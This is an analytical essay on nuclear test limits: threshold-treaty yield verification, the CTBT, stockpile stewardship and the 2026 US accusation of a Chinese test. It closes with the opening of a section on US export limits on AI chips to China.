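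The 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining within the American government. The head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger raised the proposal to 150 after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Van der Vink and Paine point out that foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, and conclude that Washington most likely chose 150 because it would disrupt the American weapons programme least.

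Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, which officials called the "whoops" clause. The Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were observing the 150-kiloton limit from 31 March 1976.

### The rush before the deadline

The 21 months between signature and deadline were meant to give the two sides time to negotiate a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. They also gave weapons designers time to finish their large tests. The United States tested prototypes at about 300 to 1,000 kilotons, roughly two to seven times the coming limit. In 1987 the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two main American centres of warhead design, testified that tests just before the deadline had provided enough data to certify the warheads for the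 MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) reports that the Soviet Union set off several explosions of 500 kilotons or more at Novaya Zemlya in this period. Evidence that the Soviets were rushing is weaker. Between 1973 and 1976 they were deploying new missiles with warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons, which needed tests anyway, and they had already carried out several high-yield tests in the autumn of 1973, before anyone had proposed a threshold. The American evidence is better because the laboratory's director himself linked the tests to the warheads and the deadline. This kind of rush changes the timing of tests but not the method. It still weakened the limit's effect for years, because both countries entered the treaty with a stock of newly tested high-yield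 designs.

### How to estimate a yield from far away

The treaty limited the energy of an explosion, which a foreign government could not measure directly. What it could measure was the shaking of the ground. The fastest seismic waves, called P waves, travel through the body of the Earth, and stations on other continents can record them. Analysts take the logarithm of the wave's height divided by its period, correct for distance, and average the results from many stations to obtain a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, using past explosions of known size. For part of Shagan River, the main Soviet site for large tests in Kazakhstan, Sykes obtained

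magnitude = 4.483 + 0.787 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A test at exactly 150 kilotons should therefore register a magnitude of about 6.2.

American analysts originally based their formula on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. Nevada sits on unusually hot rock, which absorbs P waves, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan is cold and transmits them well. The same explosion registers about 0.35 units less in Nevada. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without correcting for this offset overstates the yield by a factor of

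10^(0.35 / 0.787) = 2.8

so a lawful test at 150 kilotons looks like one of 418. The result changes little if the slope in the formula is somewhat different. A slope of 0.75 gives about 440 kilotons, and the 0.8 that Evernden and Marsh use for large explosions gives about 410.

In 1965, the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on Amchitka, where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Scientists working for the Defense Department published evidence of the offset in the early 1970s, but the government did not accept that it existed until 1977, when it adopted a correction of 0.2. This was about half of what the seismic data suggested, because officials preferred overestimating Soviet tests to missing a violation. The table applies Sykes's slope to a test of exactly 150 kilotons.

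| Correction the analyst applies | Apparent yield if the true offset is 0.35 | Apparent yield if the true offset is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 418 kilotons | 560 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 233 kilotons | 312 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons | 201 kilotons |

With the official correction, a Soviet test at the legal limit would have looked like a clear violation.

Intelligence about Soviet missiles provided a check independent of seismology. With the correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union seemed to have conducted almost no tests before 1976 between 300 and 600 kilotons, the range in which American intelligence placed its new warheads. Five tests seemed to fall between 600 and 800 kilotons, but there was no known Soviet warhead of that size. A correction of 0.35 puts those five tests at 400 to 500 kilotons, within the range estimated for the new warheads.

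Individual measurements also scatter at random. In the 1970s the American government described its estimates as accurate to "a factor of 2", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Averaging several independent kinds of measurement reduces the scatter. If each has an uncertainty factor of K, averaging n of them gives a factor of K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. Averaging does not correct a wrong offset, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction.

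### The accusation of Soviet cheating

From 1981 to 1990 the Reagan and Bush administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, usually calling the violations "likely". They based the charge partly on several Soviet tests that had higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, which the offset explains. The magnitude of the largest tests in Kazakhstan also rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 within a few years of the deadline, and some officials inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested at the limit and then exceeded it. By Sykes's formula, however, those magnitudes correspond to about 50 and 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions another possible reason for the rise, that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

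Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, avoided the problem of hot rock by using waves that travel along the Earth's surface. They calculated yields for explosions that had released little natural stress from the surrounding rock, since that release can distort surface waves, and used the results to recalibrate the P-wave formula for Kazakhstan. The estimated yields of the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical and close to 150 kilotons. That the yields were similar is more certain than that they were close to 150 kilotons, because a calibration error would move all seven estimates up or down together.

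The yield estimates still left room for doubt. Even with an offset of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests in Kazakhstan. They thought the most likely explanation was a small calibration error, and argued that the Soviet Union would have gained nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. In his 1991 report, Sykes found five tests at Shagan River since 1976 with estimates above the limit, the highest at 170 kilotons. He considered all five consistent with compliance, but said his method could not rule out a breach of 10% or less.

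The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that the same method put about as many American tests above the limit. This is expected when a country tests right at a limit, since about half of the estimates will be too high. The Livermore laboratory also found no evidence of Soviet cheating. Its view deserves particular weight because the weapons laboratories were among the strongest opponents of further limits on testing.

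Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. If estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, a 300-kiloton test has less than a one in 40 chance of registering at 150 or less, and it is just as likely to register above 600. A government that cheated repeatedly could not rely on random errors to hide its violations.

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX, in which the shock wave crushes an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch it being used on an American test. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons, which was within the limit.

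van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX suited that purpose, they argue, because it needs advance preparation at a known site and is useless for finding secret tests. Their case rests partly on a former Pentagon official who described such a strategy after leaving office. Neither writer was a neutral observer, though. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, which the administration attacked, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

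### Bunching at the limit

The same measurements make the 150-kiloton limit the clearest historical case of bunching. Sykes counted the tests at Shagan River from 1976 to mid-1988 by size and found a cluster around 138 kilotons, which he attributed mainly to the treaty. American tests from 1980 to 1984 also clustered a little below 150 kilotons. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist with access to the actual yields, explained that this was partly because the laboratories tested strategic weapons at reduced yield when the full yield would have exceeded the limit.

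Tests at Shagan River also clustered around 40 and 88 kilotons, where no treaty set a limit, so the cluster at 138 does not by itself prove that the threshold had an effect. But between 1970 and June 1979 the Soviet Union carried out only three tests anywhere between 120 and 400 kilotons, all in 1972 and 1973. It then began testing regularly in the part of that range the treaty allowed, and not in the rest. Together with Kidder's explanation of the American peak, this is good evidence that designers adjusted their experiments to the limit.

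### Did the limit hold back warhead design?

Testing at reduced yield works because a thermonuclear weapon has two stages. X-rays from a small nuclear explosive, the primary, compress and ignite a second stage that supplies most of the energy. Evernden and Marsh estimate that primaries in both countries had yields of 10 to 30 kilotons at most, so designers could test them in full under the treaty. They could also test a primary with an altered second stage that kept the total yield below 150 kilotons. Richard Wagner, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 1986 that testing primaries gave reasonable assurance that a design would work at full yield.

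The limit on a test's total energy therefore still allowed its most informative part. The limit also mattered less over time as methods of extrapolating from small tests to full yield improved and as more accurate missiles could destroy targets with smaller warheads. Evernden and Marsh found that the pattern of Soviet tests came to resemble the American pattern of five to ten years earlier, without the large explosions. This suggests that Soviet designers kept following the same technical path, but the evidence is limited to the sizes of tests and does not measure the quality of the resulting warheads.

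Sykes and Davis (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, argued that observing the treaty limits had restrained Soviet development of strategic warheads. Soviet designers who wanted a new warhead of several hundred kilotons after March 1976 had to rely on extrapolation or reuse a design from before the deadline. Those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating implicitly agreed that giving up larger tests was a real restriction. Defense Department witnesses said that secret tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily significant because most Soviet land-based missiles carried warheads in the 500-kiloton range.

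These positions are compatible. The limit stopped countries from testing new high-yield warheads at full scale, which mattered more to a country that depended on large warheads and had less experience of extrapolating from smaller tests. It had little effect on the number of tests or on the development of warheads under 150 kilotons. Between the deadline and ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. Designers recovered much of the assurance they had lost, but nobody has measured how much assurance a reduced-yield test gives compared with a full one, so the leakage rate is unknown.

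### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s and 1970s both governments used nuclear explosives for civilian engineering, such as excavation. These explosives release a large amount of nuclear energy at once, as weapons do, so a government could have tested a 500-kiloton warhead and called it an excavation charge. Nixon and Brezhnev left these explosions to a separate agreement, partly because the Soviet Union wanted to continue its active programme.

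President Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. It limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as a weapon test, but allowed groups of simultaneous explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons. The group limit allowed large excavations but made compliance harder to verify. American officials had already rejected a quota on weapon tests because a country could disguise several explosions as one, and it is just as hard to distinguish the charges in a group using a distant seismograph.

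The 1976 treaty closed an obvious way around the threshold before there was evidence that anyone had used it. The United States carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1973. The Soviet Union continued until 1988, when environmental objections at home ended the programme. Its explosions in salt near Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, were within the limit, at no more than about 110 kilotons. By Sykes's estimate, they may have left cavities large enough to muffle a later test of up to 7 or 8 kilotons, which made them a concern for verifying a complete ban.

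## The comprehensive test ban, subcritical experiments and simulation

Under the 150-kiloton limit, designers could still explode a primary to see how well it worked. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids this because it covers nuclear explosions of every size, whether for weapons or engineering. A country that observes the treaty has to judge its warheads by taking them apart, running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and calculating the rest.

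### What the treaty bans

The treaty enters into force only when all 44 states named in its annex have ratified it. These are the states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), a guide by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, including 35 of the 44 required. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the status of the United States.

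According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the American signature, even without ratification, rules out testing until a president formally announces that the country does not intend to ratify. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so how far the signature still binds the United States is debatable.

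The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration told the Senate that a definition was "unnecessary and would be problematic". The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997) explains that the negotiating history nevertheless rules out any explosive yield, even the equivalent of a milligram of high explosive. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) all take a nuclear explosion to mean a test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30*, a 2026 speech by the association's director, Daryl Kimball.

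"Zero yield" therefore does not mean that no atoms split. Each fission in plutonium releases about three neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of them that cause another fission. If *k* is below 1, a single fission leads to a limited number in total:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.9, one fission leads to an average of ten in total before the reaction dies out. With *k* at 1.1, each generation is a tenth larger than the last, and the number of fissions per generation grows a thousandfold in about 73 generations. The accepted line between permitted and banned experiments is *k* = 1, which separates reactions that die out from those that sustain themselves. The figures in the Arms Control Association's article show that this line does not correspond to any particular amount of energy.

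| Activity | Nuclear energy released, as weight of high explosive | Status under the American reading |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiments of 1997 | none detected, with instruments sensitive to less than 1 milligram | allowed |
| Power reactor of 1,000 megawatts, in one millisecond | 0.5 kilograms | allowed |
| Hydronuclear experiments of 1958–61 | up to 2 kilograms | banned |
| Laser fusion at the National Ignition Facility, as planned | up to 25 kilograms | allowed |

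The treaty thus allows a laser experiment that releases more than ten times as much energy as a banned plutonium experiment. The American justification rests on a 1975 statement at an NPT conference, which exempted millimetre-sized pellets whose energy a vessel can safely contain. Unlike a plutonium assembly just above *k* = 1, which is a small version of a bomb, the laser fills a building the size of a football field and cannot be used as one.

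### Hydronuclear experiments, 1958–1961

An earlier halt to testing had allowed experiments just above that line. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States carried out more than 40 "hydronuclear" experiments, some in shallow wells at Los Alamos and some in Nevada. Conventional explosives compressed plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction began, and the government limited the fission energy to the equivalent of 2 kilograms of high explosive.

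The main question was whether a warhead would produce a nuclear explosion if a bullet or fragment set off its conventional explosive at a single point. The American safety standard required the chance of a nuclear release above the equivalent of 2 kilograms of TNT in such an accident to be less than one in a million. An unsafe design could release the equivalent of hundreds of tons of TNT, so the experimenters started with too little nuclear material or explosive to produce such a release and increased the amount in steps. If a design proved unsafe, engineers could fill the hollow centre of its plutonium shell with a material that they would withdraw when arming the weapon.

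The moratorium probably changed the scale of this work more than its purpose, since the accidents would have worried the government anyway. The method was a limited substitute for full tests. To keep a normal implosion within the 2-kilogram limit, designers would have to remove much of the explosive or fill the shell with dense gas, and the result would no longer resemble the real weapon. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, concluded that such experiments would add little to confidence in the stockpile. The zero-yield reading ruled out a method that the United States had already used, but that method had limited value for a country whose designs had passed their safety tests.

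### The conditions for accepting zero yield

Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that the United States would seek a zero-yield treaty. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) quotes his statement that "as a part of this arrangement" he was ordering a new yearly certification that US nuclear weapons remained safe and reliable. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, he attached six safeguards, including a promise to maintain modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes. The safeguards were a compensating programme, like Kennedy's for the 1963 ban.

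The programme that was supposed to make the comprehensive test ban treaty acceptable did not win over the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999. According to the National Research Council, an important reason was doubt about whether the country could maintain its weapons without tests. The United States has kept both the programme and its pause in testing.

The last American test was in September 1992, four years before the treaty. A law passed the following month imposed a nine-month pause, which Clinton extended. The armed services also had no requirement for a new warhead that needed testing. The National Academy of Sciences notes that designs had come close to the limits set by physics by the early 1980s. Much of the decline in new designs would therefore have happened without a ban. The replacement programme is more closely linked to the ban, because the government created it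 to do without tests.

### What the tests had supplied

The programme had less to replace than it might seem, because nuclear tests gave only weak statistical evidence of a warhead's reliability. The United States typically used about six tests to develop a new model of warhead, and France reportedly used about 22. If identical warheads worked only 61% of the time, they would pass six tests in a row about once in 20 attempts, so six successes rule out only reliabilities below 61% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Twenty-two successes would rule out those below 87%, and demonstrating a reliability of 95% would take 59 successes in a row. Development tests also differed from one another, so they gave even weaker statistical evidence than these figures suggest.

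After testing a warhead design, the United States relied on inspection to monitor the stockpile. In the last decade of testing it exploded one warhead from the stockpile each year, but almost all were newly made, so they gave no information about ageing. The National Academy of Sciences calls nuclear testing "intrinsically ill-suited" to monitoring the stockpile's health.

### The American replacement programme

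In 1997 the Department of Energy expected to spend an average of about $4.5 billion a year over the next five years on its "stockpile stewardship" programme. The programme combines inspection with several kinds of experiment and uses computer models to connect the results.

In the 1990s, the armed services returned 11 warheads of each type every year for surveillance. Technicians X-rayed them, took them apart and tested the components. A modern warhead has several thousand parts, and the treaty restricts the testing of only its nuclear core. The rest can go through full trials, including flights on missiles with an inert warhead. Parts with a short life, such as the containers of tritium gas, need regular replacement. Studies at Los Alamos and Livermore found that the plutonium cores, or "pits", should last at least 85 to 100 years. Inspection can find a crack or corrosion, but it can't show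 whether the warhead would still work with that damage. Surveillance funding fell from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, before rising to a planned $239 million for 2011.

To see how a flaw affects an implosion, experimenters can replace the plutonium with an inert metal, set off the explosives and take X-ray pictures of the collapsing shell. The Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test Facility at Los Alamos was designed to photograph the shell from two directions and at two moments. One view from any direction is enough for a perfectly spherical implosion, but an irregular flaw requires many more than two, as in a medical CT scan. The pictures show whether the shell collapses as intended up to the point where a chain reaction would start. Because the inert metal can't sustain a chain reaction, the experiment gives no information about the nuclear explosion itself.

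Subcritical experiments use real plutonium in amounts and shapes that keep *k* below 1. The United States began them in 1997 and carried out its 34th on 14 May 2024, according to *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024). They take place nearly 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert, in tunnels where experimenters originally blasted one alcove at a time and then sealed it. One participant, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, explained how they began: "We had to prove we could do something, and we could learn something." The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, described the 2024 experiment as the first in a series called Nimble, with Livermore as its partner (NNSA, 2024). The Hiroshima Peace Media Center reported that the next would follow in the first half of 2025, so the total today is at least 34.

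These experiments measure how plutonium moves and deforms under a strong shock, and test whether old plutonium behaves like new. They can't reproduce what happens after a chain reaction starts. In most modern primaries, the heat of fission sets off fusion in a little gas, which releases more neutrons and greatly increases the yield. Subcritical experiments never reach the conditions needed for this step, called boosting.

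**Laser fusion.** A 1997 estimate put the cost of the National Ignition Facility at Livermore at about $1.3 billion. Its lasers heat the inside of a small container, which emits X-rays that compress a pellet of hydrogen isotopes until the isotopes fuse. By 2012 the facility was complete and had begun experiments with a megajoule of laser energy. It produces some of the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, which conventional explosives can't, but in a tiny volume and without a warhead's geometry. According to the Arms Control Association's article, only part of the facility's work directly concerns the stockpile, and much of that part keeps experts in practice in case testing resumes.

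**Computer models.** Designers had always used calculations to estimate how a warhead would perform under conditions they had not tested. Earlier programs could treat it as a sphere or as a shape with one axis of symmetry. Cracks and warped joints break the symmetry and need a full three-dimensional calculation. If a model needs 1,000 points along each dimension, then:

| Shape | Points to calculate |
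|---|---|
| Sphere | 1,000 |
| One axis of symmetry | 1,000,000 |
| No symmetry | 1,000,000,000 |

The last step alone requires at least a thousand times as much computing. The Department of Energy therefore paid for new supercomputers through a program first called the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative. The 1997 plan was for machines that could do several trillion operations a second, and by 2012 the laboratories had machines about a thousand times faster. A model can estimate whether a crack matters, but the estimate is only as good as the model's equations for the materials and the explosion. Users check the simulated early stages against the X-ray and plutonium experiments, and the final stages against old nuclear test results.

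Instead of stewardship, the United States could have chosen a simpler approach that specialists call "custodianship". Factories would replace warheads' critical parts on a fixed schedule, whether or not they showed damage, using the original designs and processes. According to the Arms Control Association's article, this might cost less than stewardship. However, it would not keep weapons designers employed or give them much new knowledge. The choice of the more scientific programme suggests that the government wanted to preserve its design expertise as well as its existing warheads.

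### Can the laboratories maintain the old warheads?

Critics of the test ban predicted that confidence in the stockpile would erode. In 1983 the defence consultant J. W. Rosengren pointed to faults in deployed warheads as evidence that repairs could require new tests. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder found that almost all of the faults either could be corrected without a test or came from designs that had not been tested enough. The National Academy of Sciences adds that the known failures all appeared within three years of a warhead entering service, and every type in today's stockpile is far older.

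In 2012 the National Research Council found that the technical means of maintaining warheads without testing were better than the 2002 study had expected. The laboratories had diagnosed and solved several problems, and their directors had certified every year that they did not need a nuclear test. The certifications are weaker evidence than the solved problems, because a director who refused to certify would be asking the president to end the testing moratorium.

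The worst difficulties came from old factories and lost skills. The W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, contains a material code-named Fogbank. After production stopped in the mid-1990s, the programme did not re-establish and certify the manufacturing process until 2008. A nuclear test could have revealed a faulty new batch, but not how to make a good one. Spending on new laboratories can make such problems worse by drawing money and skilled people away from routine maintenance, as the Arms Control Association's article warned in 1997.

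### Can they produce new ones?

The opposite concern is that tools for maintaining warheads can also be used to design new ones. The Arms Control Association's article acknowledges that much of the American programme aims to preserve the ability to design, test, make and certify new weapons if the treaty collapses. It argues that without tests, designers would lose confidence in new designs before taking them very far. It says the treaty blocks radical ideas such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and that no country could have much confidence in a new, untested two-stage weapon.

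The National Academy of Sciences agreed that a test ban would prevent the United States from certifying new designs with as much confidence as it has in the old ones. But it saw no such obstacle to putting a nuclear core that had passed its tests into a modified or new delivery system. The military could thus obtain a new weapon without a new nuclear design. The main constraint on building more weapons of existing designs was the capacity to make pits.

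By 2012 the boundary had moved. The earlier study had advised the laboratories to change as little as possible in the nuclear package. The National Research Council now considered larger changes credible, and distinguished three ways of renewing an old warhead:

- *Refurbishment* keeps the nuclear parts or replaces them with nearly identical ones.
- *Reuse* brings in nuclear parts from another warhead that the country has already fielded.
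- *Replacement* uses parts based on tested designs but not identical to them.

A series of small replacements could eventually produce a warhead quite different from the one the country tested. The National Research Council set the limit for such changes at the range of designs covered by American tests, and advised judging each change separately because some would require better scientific understanding than the laboratories had.

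The laboratories' method of assessment shows why this limit matters. They compare a margin M, the difference between the best estimate of performance and the minimum needed, with the uncertainty U in both figures. A ratio M/U well above 1 means high confidence. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a primary must release 8 units of energy to ignite the second stage.

| Design | Best estimate | M | U | M/U |
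|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested warhead | 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Same warhead with some new parts | 11 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar design | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The unfamiliar design has the same expected performance as the old one, but its designers know much less about how wrong that estimate could be. Experiments and faster computers reduce U, and so allow larger changes than were safe in 1996. They reduce it least for a design whose nuclear behaviour differs from anything in the old tests, because there are no test data to check the final stages of the calculation. Designers can also increase M by making a primary more powerful than necessary, though this adds some size or weight.

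The obstacle to a new design is therefore doubt about whether it will work, and governments differ in how much doubt they will accept. According to the Arms Control Association's article, even a country without nuclear weapons could secretly build a simple uranium bomb and be reasonably confident in it without a test, but it would have very little confidence in a two-stage weapon. The United States has been cautious, and two proposed projects, a warhead for attacking underground targets and a "Reliable Replacement Warhead", did not go ahead. The National Research Council attributes such cancellations to a mixture of technical and political objections, missing policy guidance and lack of money, so they do not prove that the laboratories lacked the ability.

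Two senators wrote to the Defense Secretary on 24 November 2026 to ask about plans for new lower-yield nuclear weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. Such a weapon could use a nuclear core the United States tested decades ago.

So far, stewardship has replaced almost everything that testing contributed to maintaining old warheads. It has restored some of the freedom to modify them, but much less of the ability to introduce a radically different design with confidence. A single leakage rate would not show these differences.

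### The advantage of a large archive

The United States has data from more than 1,000 nuclear explosions, and China is known to have carried out 45. At the American rate of about six tests per weapon model, 45 tests would have been enough to develop seven models, and at the reported French rate only two. The comparison is crude because many tests served other purposes, but it suggests how few of the possible designs a small number of tests can cover. A country with few tests can buy a fast computer, but it has fewer results for correcting its simulations and fewer proven parts to reuse.

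The totals overstate the difference somewhat. Most of the useful American data comes from the last 25 years of testing, when the instruments were better and the designs closer to those in service. A small archive may also be adequate for maintaining the warheads it covers. According to the Arms Control Association's article, all five recognised nuclear powers should be able to keep their existing weapons reliable, if necessary by remaking them to the same specifications. A small archive is more of a disadvantage for a country that wants to improve its designs.

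China appears to be in that position. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes the country as making progress on new and smaller warheads. A ban that allows simulation therefore limits China's options more than America's and gives China a stronger reason to want data from small tests. The evidence that China has conducted such tests is much weaker than the evidence that it has a motive to.

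### How small an explosion the monitors can detect

The treaty's International Monitoring System will have 337 stations and laboratories, more than 90% of which are ready. They record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the system, says it can detect nuclear tests with yields of about 500 tons and above. That is 250,000 times the 2-kilogram limit of the old hydronuclear experiments. A nuclear explosion with a yield between those two figures would break the treaty and might go undetected.

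The detection threshold is lower at some sites. Comparing a new signal with recordings of past explosions at the same site may reveal an underground test of a few tons or less, according to a study by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin quoted by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A country can make detection harder by decoupling the explosion, which means setting it off in a large cavity to weaken the seismic signal. In a salt cavern, this has reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The National Research Council estimated a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 300-ton explosion would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons in hard rock, or about 4 tons in salt. But the country could not be sure of the factor in advance, so it would risk producing a larger signal than it intended.

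Even a concealed test would give limited information. The National Research Council judged that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple, unboosted weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help improve implosion designs and prove some of them. A hydronuclear experiment just above the treaty's limit would mainly help with safety, checks on parts of the design codes and some simple weapons.

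### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 the American under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling. The official text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), also says that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Earlier American reports had expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, China's former test site, but had not directly accused China of breaking its commitments. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said the alleged test took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75.

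China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. In a statement published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the Chinese ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first response, that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February, Floyd added that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tons, and that this data alone could not establish their cause.

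The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR independently found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the stated time. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. Explosions typically produce this pattern, but an earthquake can appear to do so too, especially when only one good station records it, as happened here. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast as Arms Race Fears* (2026) reports that an analysis of satellite images by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, was also inconclusive.

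The reported magnitude is at least compatible with the American account. Sykes's formula for Shagan River, in neighbouring Kazakhstan, converts a magnitude of 2.75 into a yield of about 6 tons. If the event was an explosion in a rock cavity that muffled it by a factor of 20 to 40, its true yield would have been about 125 to 250 tons. But the formula is based on much larger explosions at a different site, and the calculation assumes that the event was an explosion, when a small earthquake could have the same magnitude.

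No independent source had confirmed the accusation by October 2026, as Kimball noted in his speech. The United States may have unpublished evidence. Based on public evidence, a nuclear test is possible but unproven.

The US experiment imitating a decoupled test, which Trevithick described, took place in Nevada on 30 September 2026. The instruments included seismometers, sound sensors and electromagnetic sensors (NNSA, 2026), and the experimenters added radioactive tracers to the explosives. News reports in October gave the depth as about 300 metres. The data may help analysts recognise a muffled explosion, but it cannot improve the recordings from 2020.

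Inspectors could settle such cases by looking for radioactive traces or a cavity, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, Floyd told Elena Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* ("It worries me when states allow for a return to nuclear testing"). The Trump administration is pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

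### Will the United States test again?

President Trump said on 30 October 2025 that he had ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was ambiguous because the Department of Energy, not the military, tests warheads, and it already does so in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought he meant missile tests. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion that followed. DiNanno said in a February speech that the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. American reports had previously alleged that Russia conducted such tests, which Russia denies.

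In October 2026 the US government had still not clearly said whether it would resume explosive nuclear testing, according to a report on the tunnel experiment in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi (*ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). Russia has said it would test if the United States did. Floyd fears a "domino effect" in which other countries also test, some for the first time (Kommersant, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*).

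The United States would learn something from new tests, but countries with smaller archives of test data could learn more. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* warned that renewed American testing would give other countries a chance to catch up.

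## Export limits on AI chips

Test bans restrict the governments that agree to them, whereas export controls restrict a seller in order to limit a foreign buyer. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia, and Chinese companies want them to train and run AI models. Nvidia can respond to the controls by redesigning its chips to stay within the limits, and Chinese developers can look for ways to train good models on the chips they can still get. The rules and the chip specifications document Nvidia's response in detail, but it is much less certain that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient.

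### The 2022 rule and the slower links

Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips. Each does part of the arithmetic and exchanges results with the others, so the speed of training depends on how fast the chips calculate and how fast data moves between them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted a chip only if its calculation speed and its data transfer speed both reached set limits.

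The limit on data links was 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic with the chip's own memory. The limit on processing was 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip reached it with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The Bureau later named this measure "total processing performance", or TPP.

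These limits closely matched the A100, a 2020 Nvidia chip with links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 4,992. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, had the full processing power of Nvidia's newer H100, more than three times the limit, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Both chips were legal because the rule put no limit on processing power in a chip with slow enough links.

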